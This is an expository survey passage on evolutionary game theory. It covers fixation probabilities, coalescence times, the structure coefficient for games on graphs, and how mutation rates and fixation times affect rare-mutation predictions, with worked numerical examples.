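The star is consistent with the earlier proofs that inclusive fitness and fixation probability agree. In *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), Taylor, Day and Wild describe the two measures as equivalent "given certain assumptions", and they use "homogeneous" to mean vertex-transitive. All positions on such a graph have the same reproductive value, so a mutant's starting position makes no difference. Tarnita and Taylor accept these results, but they object that later publications cited the equivalence without mentioning the restriction.

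In 2012 Taylor and Wes Maciejewski analysed games in which two cooperators each receive a bonus d on top of the usual payoffs, and assumed that the weighted inclusive fitness effect gave the right answer on any graph. Taylor's later review corrects this assumption, which was too broad, but the result stands on vertex-transitive graphs. There, under weak selection and rare mutation, one can treat the game as an ordinary donation game with benefit b + d/2 and cost c − d/2. In a large well-mixed population, for example, A is favoured over B if the adjusted cost is negative, that is, if d > 2c. Inclusive fitness can therefore handle some games whose payoffs are not additive.

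Allen and McAvoy prove, without assuming symmetry, that the average change weighted by reproductive value has the same sign as ρ_A − ρ_B if each pattern of births and deaths is as likely in the all-A population as in the all-B population. The star with accumulated payoffs violates this condition under birth-death updating, because the hub reproduces more often among cooperators than among defectors. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can also fail under death-birth updating with accumulated payoffs, because neighbours with different numbers of partners may compete on unequal terms among cooperators but on equal terms among defectors, yet the extra term is still zero.

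Other later work has used inclusive fitness alongside other measures rather than replacing them with it. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) derives its conditions for success from fixation probabilities, then calculates the inclusive fitness effect of cooperation at each vertex. *Invasion fitness, inclusive fitness, and reproductive numbers in heterogeneous populations* (Lehmann, Mullon and colleagues, 2016) examines which fitness measures identify a strategy that no mutant can invade. This is a separate question from which of two strategies has the higher fixation probability.

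Classical inclusive fitness theory also assumed, often implicitly, a population so large that both types persist for a long time between mutations. Selection then acts nearly all the time, and the effect of where mutants arise is negligible by comparison. Tarnita and Taylor ask whether migration could produce a similar effect in a large population made up of many small islands that receive new types from elsewhere. They suspect it could, but only if migrants' birthplaces affected where they settled, for instance if those born at a hub tended to settle on leaves. They leave the full analysis to others.

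## Comparing fixation probabilities in games on graphs

The three-vertex star is small enough to work through by hand, but most larger graphs have far too many states for a direct calculation. A general shortcut is also unlikely. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* cites a proof that, at arbitrary selection strength, no algorithm can find the favoured strategy in a time that grows only as a power of N, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). The problem becomes manageable under weak selection because the population behaves almost as it would under neutral drift.

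### Selection as a small tilt on neutral drift

Let x̂ be A's share of the population, weighted by reproductive value. It starts a contest at A's neutral fixation probability and ends, on average, at ρ_A. The difference is the sum of the expected changes along the way:

ρ_A = x̂_start + Σ_s t(s) Δ̂(s)

Here t(s) is the expected number of steps the population spends in the mixed state s, and Δ̂(s) is the expected change in x̂ during one of those steps. This equation is exact at any strength of selection, but t(s) is as hard to calculate as ρ_A itself.

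Under neutral drift Δ̂(s) is zero in every state, so under weak selection it is approximately δ times some quantity Δ̂′(s), the tilt. Selection also changes t(s), but that change is of order δ and multiplies a tilt that is already of order δ, so it affects ρ_A only at order δ². We can therefore use the neutral times t°(s):

ρ_A ≈ x̂_start + δ Σ_s t°(s) Δ̂′(s)

McAvoy and Allen prove this for any population of fixed size and structure. For the well-mixed Moran process, their result gives the earlier formula for ρ_A, with weights N − j.

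### Tracing lineages back to a common ancestor

The sum still runs over all the mixed states, but in the donation game it is enough to know, for every pair of positions, how long both hold As during a neutral contest, rather than how long the population spends in each state. This is because a player's payoff is the help its neighbours give minus its own cost, so the tilt is a sum of terms that each depend on the types at only two positions.

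We find these times by tracing the ancestry of two individuals backwards. If the population started with a single A, two individuals can both be As only if they descend from it, so their lineages must have merged. If that first A was equally likely to arise at any position, the merged lineage leads back to it with probability 1/N. The time that two positions are both As therefore depends only on how quickly their lineages merge.

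Under death-birth updating, a lineage traced backwards moves from each vertex to a random neighbour. Let τ_ij be the average number of moves before lineages from i and j meet, when one of the two, chosen at random, moves each time. Then τ_ii = 0, and for different vertices

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k p_ik τ_kj + ½ Σ_k p_jk τ_ik

where p_ik is the probability that a lineage at i moves to k. These coalescence times also have a meaning forwards in time: τ_ij is the expected number of steps for which the occupants of i and j differ in type during a neutral contest.

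A graph of 100 vertices has 4,950 pairs, and therefore 4,950 equations, but about 10³⁰ states. In a general two-strategy game, a player's payoff depends jointly on its own type and its partner's, so the tilt involves three positions at a time and the system also includes more than 160,000 triples. McAvoy and Allen show that the number of equations grows as N^(D+1) if the tilt in each replacement probability involves the types of up to D individuals jointly. Standard methods solve n linear equations in about n³ operations, so doubling the population multiplies the number of operations by about 64 for pairs and 512 for triples.

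### The donation game under death-birth updating

When an individual dies under death-birth updating, its neighbours compete for the place, so a player's rivals are two steps away from it. Let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps. With payoffs averaged over neighbours and mutants equally likely to arise anywhere, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is

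ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N) [b(t_3 − t_1) − c t_2]

The last term arises because a cooperator always loses c, while a rival two steps away loses it only when it too is a cooperator. The other term compares the help a cooperator gets from neighbours one step away with the help its rival gets from individuals three steps away from the cooperator. The larger t_3 is compared with t_1, the more of the cooperators' help goes to other cooperators and the less to their rivals. For a lone defector the bracket changes sign, so the two tests in the earlier section agree.

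On a vertex-transitive graph with k neighbours each, these times have simple values. Lineages from neighbouring vertices take N − 1 moves to meet on average, so t_1 = N − 1. Lengthening the walk by one step amounts to making one of the moves in advance, which reduces the average by 1. The exception is a walk that has already returned to its starting point. Its two ends coincide, and an extra step separates them and adds N − 1. A two-step walk returns with probability 1/k and a one-step walk never does, so t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N − 3 + N/k. Cooperation is therefore favoured if b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), or, when N is greater than 2k,

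b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

| Neighbours k | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 2.04 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 4.26 | 4 |
| 8 | never | 36 | 9.33 | 8 |

The last column gives the rule b/c > k, which Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006. If N is 2k or less, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. McAvoy and Allen note that the formula for ρ_A holds on every unweighted graph whose vertices all have k neighbours, whether or not the graph is vertex-transitive and no matter where the first cooperator arises.

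The threshold can be checked on the cycle with N = 10, where two lineages d steps apart take d(10 − d) moves on average to meet. This gives 9, 16 and 21 moves for distances of 1, 2 and 3. A one-step walk always ends next to its starting point, so t_1 = 9. A two-step walk ends at its starting point half the time and two steps away otherwise, so t_2 = 8. A three-step walk ends three steps away with probability 1/4 and next to its starting point otherwise, so t_3 = 12. The threshold is therefore t_2/(t_3 − t_1) = 8/(12 − 9) = 8/3.

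We can also reach this result without tracing lineages. The descendants of a single mutant on a cycle always form one unbroken block, so the number of cooperators describes the state and the product formula for ρ_A/ρ_B applies. If the defector next to the block dies, the cooperator at the edge, which earns b/2 − c, competes for the empty place with a defector further out, which earns nothing. If the cooperator at the edge dies instead, the cooperator behind it, which earns b − c, competes with the defector next to the block, which earns b/2. In both cases the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b/2 − c, which explains why the threshold for b/c is 2 on a very long cycle.

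Cooperators do worse when they are nearly extinct or have nearly taken over. To first order in δ, each of the five states with three to seven cooperators contributes b/2 − c to the logarithm of ρ_A/ρ_B. The states with two or eight cooperators contribute b/4 − c each. The states with one or nine contribute −c/2 each, because a lone cooperator receives no help and a lone defector has only cooperators for neighbours. The total is 3b − 8c, which is positive when b/c exceeds 8/3, the same threshold as before. A longer cycle has more middle states, so the four at the ends matter less.

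These effects are small. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator on this cycle has a 10.05 per cent chance of taking over, and a lone defector has a 9.95 per cent chance.

McAvoy and Allen's method also covers populations that start with several cooperators, where the b/c threshold depends on how they are arranged. On the ten-vertex cycle, cooperation is more likely to fix from two neighbouring cooperators than under neutral drift if b/c exceeds 2.5. If the two start three or more steps apart, b/c must exceed 2.8.

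### Why birth-death updating gives no threshold

Under birth-death updating on a cycle, the block of cooperators grows when a cooperator at its edge replaces the neighbouring defector with its own offspring, and shrinks when the defector replaces the cooperator. If there are at least two of each type, both individuals have one cooperating neighbour and receive b/2. The cooperator also loses c, so its payoff is lower by c for any value of b. The difference rises to c + b/2 when there is only one cooperator or only one defector.

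Under birth-death updating, unlike death-birth, a player competes with its neighbours, who are also the players it helps. In terms of coalescence times, the condition on a vertex-transitive graph becomes b(t_2 − t_1) − c t_1 > 0. Since t_1 = N − 1 and t_2 = t_1 − 1, the left-hand side is −b − c(N − 1), which is negative for any positive b and c. Dividing by N − 1 gives −c − b/(N − 1), the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population. Cooperators on the graph still form clusters, but competition within the clusters cancels the advantage. Allen, Nowak and Dieckmann (2015) therefore warn in *Adaptive dynamics with interaction structure* that modellers need to choose the update rule with care. The death-birth rule plausibly describes people who imitate successful neighbours, but birth-death seems more natural for cells that divide and push a neighbour out, and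 the rule b/c > k would then be misleading.

### Irregular graphs

Before 2017, exact thresholds were known only for graphs whose vertices all have the same number of neighbours and for a few special cases. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* shows that the death-birth formula above holds on every connected graph with two-way edges, weighted or unweighted. The threshold is t_2/(t_3 − t_1), and a computer can find it by solving the equations for the pairs.

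Neither the average number of neighbours nor the full list of degrees determines this threshold. On a star, every walk with an odd number of steps joins the hub to a leaf, so t_3 = t_1 and cooperation is never favoured. Joining two large stars by an edge between their hubs gives a threshold of 5/2. Joining the hubs of many large stars to one another lowers it to 3/2, which is less than the average number of neighbours, about two. Of the 112 connected graphs with six vertices, 43 have a positive threshold, and some graphs with identical lists of degrees have different thresholds. In a sample of 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 vertices, 71 per cent had a positive threshold.

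Most of the remaining graphs have a negative threshold, because t_3 is smaller than t_1. Selection cannot favour cooperation on these graphs, but it can favour spite, where a type gives up a payoff of c to harm its neighbours, if the harm is large enough compared with c. On a complete graph, the harm must exceed c(N − 1).

Cooperation does best where individuals have strong ties to a single partner. Suppose that 100 individuals are all connected to one another by edges of weight 1, except that each has one partner to whom its edge has weight w. The weights determine both how much each interaction counts and where offspring go. The threshold is then

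(w + 98)² / [(w − 2)² − 100]

which is positive only if w is above 12. It is about 4.0 at w = 102 and 1.2 at w = 1,002. With very strong ties, almost any help that produces a net benefit is favoured.

Cooperators can have a larger advantage on a graph with a higher threshold than on one with a lower threshold. The first-order effect on ρ_A is b times one number minus c times another, and the threshold gives only their ratio. McAvoy and Allen compare two graphs of 50 vertices with b = 10 and c = 1, adding up payoffs instead of averaging them, and find that the graph with the higher threshold raises a cooperator's fixation probability by more.

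### The structure coefficient

The donation game has only two parameters, but a single number also settles the comparison for every other two-strategy game. To first order in δ, ρ_A − ρ_B is a weighted sum of the four payoffs. Exchanging the names of A and B must reverse its sign, so a_AA and a_BB have opposite weights, and so do a_AB and a_BA. Dividing by the weight of a_AB leaves one unknown, σ, and A is favoured over B if

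σ a_AA + a_AB > a_BA + σ a_BB

Corina Tarnita and colleagues proved this in 2009 and called σ the structure coefficient. It depends on the population structure, the update rule and, at higher mutation rates, the mutation rate, but not on the game. It measures how much payoffs between players of the same type count relative to payoffs between players of different types.

Since σ is the same for every game, the donation game is enough to find it. Substituting its payoffs gives σ(b − c) − c > b, and if σ is above 1 this means

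b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1)

On a large graph with k neighbours and death-birth updating the threshold is k, so σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Putting this value back into the right-hand side gives 2k/2, which is k again. Allen and colleagues list values for finite populations too:

| Structure and update rule | σ | Example with N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, Moran process | (N − 2)/N | 0.8 |
| Vertex-transitive, birth-death | (N − 2)/N | 0.8 |
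| Vertex-transitive, death-birth | [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N] | 2.2 on a cycle |

For the cycle, 3.2/1.2 is 8/3, as before. The two update rules produce the same clustering of types on a given graph but have different values of σ, so σ depends on who competes with whom as well as on clustering.

Structure can change which strategy is favoured even in games without altruism. In a stag hunt with payoffs (5, 0, 3, 3), stag hunters are favoured over hare hunters if 5σ > 3 + 3σ, or σ > 1.5. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1, so hare hunting is favoured. On a large graph with death-birth updating, stag hunting is favoured if everyone has fewer than five neighbours. In the earlier game with payoffs (1, 3, 4, 1), σ cancels because a_AA = a_BB, and B is favoured over A on every structure to which the theorem applies.

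Comparing ρ_A with its neutral value is harder than comparing it with ρ_B, because σ does not determine the answer in a general game and the calculation needs triples of positions. The comparison with ρ_B needs only pairs. It combines contests started by an A with contests started by a B, so for any three individuals it depends on how long they are all the same type, whichever type that is. When three individuals are not all the same type, exactly two of the three pairs differ. The time they spend in that state is therefore half the sum of the times that each pair differs. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this form to reduce its conditions to pairs.

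### Games that change during a contest

Zhang and colleagues let the game between two neighbours depend on what they did in the previous round. In their main example, two players who both cooperate next play a donation game with benefit b₁, and any other pair next plays one with a smaller benefit b₂. They approximate this process by a fixed "effective game" with payoffs (b₁ − c, −c, b₂, 0), as if the game always matched the players' current strategies.

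On a large graph with k neighbours and death-birth updating, their condition for cooperators to be favoured over defectors becomes

b₁/c > k − (k − 1)(b₁ − b₂)/(2c)

With k = 4, c = 1, b₁ = 3.5 and b₂ = 3, the right-hand side is 3.25. Selection favours cooperation, although it would not in either game alone. A defector who exploits a cooperator now receives only b₂, while two cooperators give each other b₁.

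The result is different in the snowdrift game, in which both players receive the full benefit if either cooperates. Two cooperators split the cost and earn b₁ − c/2 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns b₂ − c and the defector b₂. Zhang and colleagues find that b₂ has no effect on whether ρ_A exceeds ρ_B. It cancels out of the structure-coefficient condition because it appears in both a_AB and a_BA, which are on opposite sides of the inequality. However, a lower b₂ makes it harder for ρ_A to exceed 1/N. Changing games therefore "inhibit" cooperation in the snowdrift game when ρ_A is compared with 1/N, but not when it is compared with ρ_B.

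The game may also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, study this case on large graphs with k neighbours and death-birth updating. They scale every game so that a_AA = 1 and a_BB = 0, and describe it by two numbers. D_g = a_BA − a_AA is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and D_r = a_BB − a_AB is the loss from being exploited. Writing D̄_g and D̄_r for their averages, weighted by how often each game is played, they find that ρ_A exceeds 1/N if

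3k > (2k² − 2k − 1) D̄_r + (k² − k + 1) D̄_g

and that ρ_A exceeds ρ_B if

D̄_r + D̄_g < 2/(k − 1)

Only averages appear because, to first order in δ, the effect of selection depends on expected payoffs. The second condition is the structure-coefficient inequality with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). For a single donation game, both conditions reduce to b/c > k.

The scaling limits how far these conditions apply to mixtures of games with different stakes. Suppose k = 4 and c = 1, and the benefit is 2 half the time and 8 the other half. The average benefit is 5, so cooperation is favoured. If we first scale each game so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, D̄_r + D̄_g is 1.14, above the limit of 0.67, and defection is favoured. Scaling gives the low-stakes game as much influence as the high-stakes one, which is right only if the stakes are equal.

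### Large populations and stronger selection

Pi and colleagues derive their conditions from a pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a type and ignores larger patterns. It gives a rate of change for the share p of As that is proportional to p(1 − p) times

k − (k² − k − 1)D̄_r − D̄_g + (k² − k − 2)(D̄_r − D̄_g)p

This expression must be positive at p = 1/3 for their first condition and at p = 1/2 for their second. These are the same points as in a large well-mixed population, and the same caution about the order of limits applies.

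For a game with payoffs (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0) on a graph where each node has four neighbours, the expression is 10p − 1, so A decreases when its frequency p is below 1/10 and increases when p is above 1/10. The expression is positive at p = 1/3, so selection favours A replacing B, provided that Nδ is small. If δ is fixed and N grows, ρ_A falls far below 1/N but still exceeds ρ_B, as in the earlier coordination game.

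Stronger selection can also change that comparison. A first-order result gives the direction in which ρ_A − ρ_B changes as δ increases from zero, but the method does not show how large δ can be for this to hold. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* provides some reassurance for modest values of δ, since its predicted thresholds were accurate in simulations at c = 1 and δ = 0.025 on four kinds of random graph with 100 vertices.

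On the ten-vertex cycle, the product formula gives ρ_A/ρ_B exactly at any δ. With b = 3 and c = 1, b/c is just above the weak-selection threshold of 8/3, and ρ_A/ρ_B is 1.01 at δ = 0.01 and 1.22 at δ = 0.5. It then falls, passing 1 at about δ = 0.71 and reaching 0.47 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.9, a lone cooperator has a fitness of only 0.1, and the number of cooperators is less than a fifth as likely to rise to two as to fall to zero. Cooperators' advantage at intermediate numbers of cooperators no longer makes up for this, so selection favours defectors even though b/c is above the threshold.

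## How rare mutation has to be

Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B predicts how a population divides its time between all A and all B only if each mutant's lineage dies out or takes over before the next mutant arises. Contests must therefore be short compared with the wait between mutations.

### How long a contest lasts

The absorption time is the average number of steps until the population is homogeneous again, whichever type wins. The fixation time is the average over contests that the mutant wins, and the extinction time is the average over those it loses. Brewster, Nowak and Tkadlec (2023), in *Fixation times on directed graphs*, relate the three through the mutant's fixation probability ρ:

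absorption time = ρ × fixation time + (1 − ρ) × extinction time

In the Moran process, a contest that starts with one neutral mutant spends an average of N/j steps with j mutants. The mean absorption time is therefore N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or roughly N ln N. For N = 100, the mean is 518 steps overall, 423 for failed invasions and N(N − 1) = 9,900 for successful ones.

If each newborn mutates with probability u, about uN ln N further mutations occur during an average contest, so u has to be well below 1/(N ln N). Making the mutant fitter doesn't loosen this limit much. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo, 2026) shows that as a mutant's fitness grows without limit, the absorption time in a well-mixed population approaches (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)). For N = 100 that is still 513 steps, because the mutants'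 offspring replace individuals at random and take a long time to replace the last few residents.

### Two very different bounds

In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012) compared the true stationary distribution with the one predicted by the two-state chain. They found that for most games in a well-mixed population, the prediction is accurate if the mutation rate is below 1/(N ln N). Coexistence games, in which the best reply to each strategy is the other one, need a rate below exp(−N)/√N. For N = 100, these bounds are about 0.002 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The results hold at any intensity of selection and for a wide class of imitation processes.

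The first bound is best read as an order of magnitude. With two neutral types, N = 100 and u = 0.002, the population still contains both types 39 per cent of the time. Lowering u to 0.0002 reduces this to 5 per cent.

The second bound is so small because selection in a coexistence game keeps both types present. In the earlier game with payoffs (1, 3, 4, 1) and fitness equal to payoff, selection holds the population near 40 per cent A. For N = 100, a contest that starts with a single A lasts about 28 billion steps on average, compared with 518 for a neutral mutant. Each additional member of the population lengthens the contest by roughly 22 per cent.

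Antal and colleagues' paper on games with multiple strategies gives the requirement for coexisting types as u ≪ e^(−λN), where λ is a constant. In this game λ is about 0.2, so u would have to be far below 1 in 28 billion. This bound is about 34 orders of magnitude less strict than that of Wu and colleagues, which is meant to cover coexistence games in general, but it is still far too strict for most purposes. If u were 1 in 100 million, about 280 further mutations would occur during a single contest.

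Weak selection removes the difficulty. In the same game with fitness 1 + δ × payoff and δ = 0.001, selection barely holds the population near the mixture, and a contest lasts about as long as a neutral one. The graph results in the previous section assume that Nδ is small, so coexistence does not invalidate them. Coexistence matters when selection is strong enough, or the population large enough, for payoffs to outweigh chance.

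### Contests in structured populations

Structure can make contests much longer. On the eight-leaf star with birth-death updating, a leaf changes type only when the hub reproduces, which happens on average once in nine steps under neutral drift, whereas in a well-mixed population any birth can change any position. The table compares the star with a well-mixed population of nine in which a newborn cannot replace its parent.

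| Neutral mutant's starting point | Absorption time | Fixation time |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population of nine | 22 | 64 |
| Hub of the star | 22 | 463 |
| Leaf of the star | 174 | 470 |

A takeover of the star lasts about seven times as long as a takeover of the well-mixed population, and this ratio grows roughly in proportion to N. The average contest on the star lasts 157 steps if mutants are equally likely to appear anywhere, but only 39 if they appear where newborns do, because most of them then start at the hub and soon die out.

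According to EvoLudo's online introduction *Evolutionary graph theory*, a large star amplifies selection by giving a mutant of fitness r the fixation probability that a mutant of fitness r² would have in a well-mixed population, but the average fixation time goes to infinity as amplification increases.

On directed graphs, a contest can last exponentially long even with constant fitness. Brewster and colleagues (2023) give an example with four columns of equal height. Edges within and between the two middle columns run both ways, while the outer columns only send offspring inwards. If mutants hold the left half and residents the right, the mutants can advance only by spreading up the third column, but residents in the fourth column keep sending offspring into it. Residents spreading up the second column face the same pressure from mutants in the first. In simulations, the fixation time grew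 exponentially with N when r = 1.1, but only as a power of N when r = 100.

Under birth-death updating on undirected graphs, the fixation time of a mutant with constant fitness r ≥ 1 grows no faster than a power of N. Brewster and colleagues' 2025 study of mixed updating extended this result to any mixture of birth-death and death-birth steps on nearly all unweighted, undirected graphs. The general bound in the 2023 paper is N¹⁴, which for N = 100 is 10²⁸ steps. This means that simulations won't take exponentially long, but the bound is too large to help decide whether a mutation rate of one in a million is rare. It also doesn't apply to games, because coexistence games last exponentially long in a well-mixed population, which is itself an undirected graph.

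As in well-mixed populations, a slightly fitter mutant can take longer to become fixed than a neutral one. On a star with three leaves, the fixation time of a mutant that starts at a leaf rises until its relative fitness r reaches about 1.023, then falls. A slight advantage saves some lineages from extinction, and these tend to take longer than average to become fixed. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues prove that on any undirected graph the fixation time falls steadily once r is large enough, though the decline need not begin at r = 1. They also find that the two types' takeover times are equal in well-mixed populations, but that this equality fails on every graph except complete graphs and cycles.

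Slow migration has a similar effect. In *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games*, Lessard (2024) derives the rare-mutation limit for a population divided into islands by taking 1/u as the unit of time, so that each contest becomes instantaneous in the limit. The long-run abundance of a strategy then depends on the fixation probabilities of single mutants that arise on a randomly chosen island. A mutant type can take over every island only after migrants have carried it there, so mutation must also be rare relative to migration.

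### When the population is almost never homogeneous

The two-state chain is inaccurate when mutation is not rare enough. In the coexistence game above, with N = 100 and u = 10⁻⁶, the population is all-B for about 1 step in 14,000 and all-A far less often. The rest of the time it is mixed, usually with around 40 per cent As. The two-state chain predicts that it is all-B almost always and all-A for 1 step in 480 million.

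The chain ranks the types correctly, since B is also the more common type in the mixture, but it is useless as a description of the population. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* therefore warns that fixation probabilities may not be the most meaningful measure for types that coexist for long periods. It adds that mutation need not be rare in cultural evolution, where a "mutation" may be someone trying out a new behaviour.

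The best defence of comparing ρ_A with ρ_B is that the ranking often holds at any mutation rate. Antal and colleagues prove this for two-strategy games in well-mixed populations. Strategy A has the higher average frequency if and only if the payoff difference Δ_j = F_A − F_B, averaged over the mixed states, is positive. The same condition had earlier been found for ρ_A > ρ_B under weak selection. The proof covers any mutation rate and any intensity of selection, provided that mutation is unbiased and the number of As changes by at most one per step. It also requires that payoffs from different opponents add up and that the two types' chances of spreading differ only through the payoff difference.

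The payoff difference Δ_j is a linear function of j, so if its average is zero, then Δ_j = −Δ_{N−j}. A's advantage when there are j As therefore equals B's advantage when there are j Bs, so the number of As is as likely to rise from j as to fall from N − j. The stationary distribution is then symmetric, and each type has an average frequency of one half. If a_AA or a_AB is raised from this balance, the number of As becomes more likely to rise and less likely to fall in the mixed states, so A becomes the more common type.

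Mutation still reduces the size of the effect. For weak selection in a large population, the formulas of Antal and colleagues for multiple strategies reduce in the two-strategy case to

average frequency of A ≈ 1/2 + δN(1 − u)(a_AA + a_AB − a_BA − a_BB) / [8(1 + Nu)]

In the stag hunt (5, 0, 2, 2) with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, stag hunters make up about 51.2 per cent of the population when mutation is very rare, 50.6 per cent at u = 0.01 and 50.1 per cent at u = 0.1.

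The pairwise comparison rule and a Moran process in which fitness is an exponential function of payoff both meet the requirement about payoff differences. The ordinary Moran process meets it only under weak selection. In the earlier game (16, 8, 1, 24), with fitness equal to payoff and N = 100, changing only the mutation rate can change which strategy is more common. When mutation is rare, the population is nearly always all-A. When nearly every newborn mutates, the population stays close to an even split, where As earn 11.96 and Bs earn 12.38, and B is slightly more common.

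### Three or more strategies

With three or more strategies, the ranking can reverse even under weak selection. In a large well-mixed population, Antal and colleagues find that strategy k has more than an equal share if

L_k + Nu H_k > 0

Here L_k is the average margin by which k is favoured over each strategy in pairwise contests, which determines the most common strategy when mutation is rare. H_k is k's payoff against an equal mixture of all the strategies, minus the average payoff in that mixture. The strategy with the largest L_k + Nu H_k is the most common.

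With two strategies, both terms depend on payoffs in an evenly split population, so they have the same sign. With a third strategy, the two terms can favour different strategies. Suppose cooperators earn 10 from each other and 1 from defectors, defectors earn 11 from cooperators and 2 from each other, and loners neither give nor receive anything. When mutation is rare, cooperators lose to defectors by 2 but beat loners by 10, while defectors beat loners by 2. L is therefore 8/3 for cooperators and 4/3 for defectors, and cooperators are the most common type. When mutation is frequent, all three types are always present in similar numbers. Defectors then earn 13/3 on average and cooperators 11/3, so defectors are the most common. The most common type changes at Nu = 2, which for N = 100 means a mutation rate of 2 per cent.

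Mutation can also help a strategy that does badly in pairwise contests. In a repeated donation game between unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators never exceed a third of the population when mutation is rare. When mutation is frequent and the game has ten rounds, they exceed a third if b/c is above 4.33, because mutation keeps many tit-for-tat players in the population and these lower the defectors' payoffs.

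### How mutation breaks up clusters

On graphs, the mutation rate can change the result even when there are only two strategies. Under death-birth updating, cooperators depend on having cooperating neighbours, and they have such neighbours because neighbours tend to share a recent ancestor. A mutation on either line of descent from that ancestor can make their strategies differ.

Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, calculate the effect exactly for weak selection on highly symmetric graphs. Let q be the probability that two neighbours are identical by descent, and k the number of neighbours each individual has. Cooperators have an average frequency above one half if

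b/c > k(1 − u)(1 − u − q) / [1 − u − q − (k − 1)q u(2 − u)]

On an infinite tree, this simplifies to b/c > k/[(k − 1)q]. When an individual dies, a cooperator competing for the place has on average q(k − 1)/k more cooperating neighbours than a defector competing for it. This extra help is worth bq(k − 1)/k, which has to exceed c. As u rises, q falls, so the threshold goes up.

The formulas give these thresholds for b/c on very large graphs:

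| Mutation rate u | Cycle, 2 neighbours | Tree, 4 neighbours | Square lattice, 4 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 2.09 | 4.01 | 4.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.31 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 3.19 | 4.82 | 5.59 |

With b/c = 3, selection favours cooperation on a large cycle at u = 0.01 but not at u = 0.1. The mutation rate can alter the outcome of other games too, because the structure coefficient σ depends on u. Near u = 0, the b/c thresholds for the cycle and the lattice rise faster than any fixed multiple of u, but rates of a few in a thousand still make little difference to them. The rule b/c > k is therefore a good guide for genetic mutation, but a poorer one for people who try new behaviour one time in ten. Under birth-death updating, Allen and colleagues find that selection does not favour cooperation at any mutation rate.

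*How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) supports this with simulations under a different set-up, in which mutation reduced the success of cooperators on every network tested. On lattices and random graphs with equal numbers of neighbours, mutation harmed cooperators most when they were common. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, it harmed them most when they were rare, perhaps because a hub surrounded by cooperators can withstand the occasional mutant defector.

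### Keeping the mutation rate in the model

Researchers who do not assume rare mutation calculate each strategy's average frequency directly. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* gives a method for doing this under weak selection, on any graph and at any mutation rate above zero. The method replaces coalescence times with the probabilities that two positions hold the same type under neutral drift with mutation. For two-strategy games, these probabilities again come from one equation per pair of positions, so keeping the mutation rate u in the model requires little extra computation.

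The method also needs a new version of reproductive value, based on tracing a random individual's line of descent back to the most recent mutation. A position has more weight the more likely it is that this mutation happened there. On the eight-leaf star with death-birth updating, the hub's weight is 1/2, its ordinary reproductive value, when mutation is very rare. It falls to 0.48 at u = 0.1, to 0.37 at u = 0.5, and towards 1/9 as u approaches 1, because a position's influence on distant descendants doesn't matter if they don't inherit its type. For goods that individuals produce for their neighbours, the effect of u need not be steady, and whether selection favours producers can depend on u.

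Several studies from 2026 work this way. Zhang and colleagues apply the method to games that change during a contest, to find when cooperators make up more than half the population on average. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) model people who belong to several groups and either contribute to a common pool in each or do not. Each person also has one of three rules for choosing whom to imitate. This makes six types, so the rare-mutation method would need thirty fixation probabilities. Wang and colleagues instead calculate each type's average frequency under weak selection and compare it with the neutral share of one sixth.

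They find that cooperation does best when people choose a successful group and then copy any of its members. On five networks of political collaboration, this rule favoured cooperation once each unit contributed returned 0.10 units to every member of the group, on average. The required return was 1.21 units when people chose a group at random and copied a successful member. At that return, contributors get back more than they put in, so there is no longer a dilemma.

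A model may also contain more than one mutation rate. In the model from *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026), cooperators are more likely to help individuals who resemble them, and both strategy and appearance can mutate. Frequent mutation of strategy makes cooperation harder to maintain, as it does on graphs, but frequent mutation of appearance makes it easier. If appearance rarely changes, nearly everyone looks alike and cooperators help defectors as readily as each other. Assuming "rare mutation" would be ambiguous here because the two rates have opposite effects on cooperation.

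### How long the long run is

Average frequencies and shares of time describe a population that has run long enough for its starting state to no longer matter. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, study how long this takes. The mixing time is the time until the probabilities of the states are within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.

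Fixation time and mixing time respond to selection in opposite ways. In a coexistence game, stronger selection brings the population to a mixture of strategies sooner and keeps it there longer, so the mixing time falls and the fixation time rises. In a coordination game, stronger selection shortens the fixation time but makes each homogeneous state harder to leave, so the mixing time grows exponentially with N.

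The rare-mutation argument therefore works best in games where its predictions can take longest to come true. Making mutation rarer brings the shares of time closer to the predicted values, but the population takes longer to reach them. In the earlier Moran process with ten individuals, a ten per cent advantage for A and u = 1 in 100,000, a population that starts all-B needs about a million steps to come within 1/4 of the stationary distribution. If mutation is ten times rarer, it needs about ten million.
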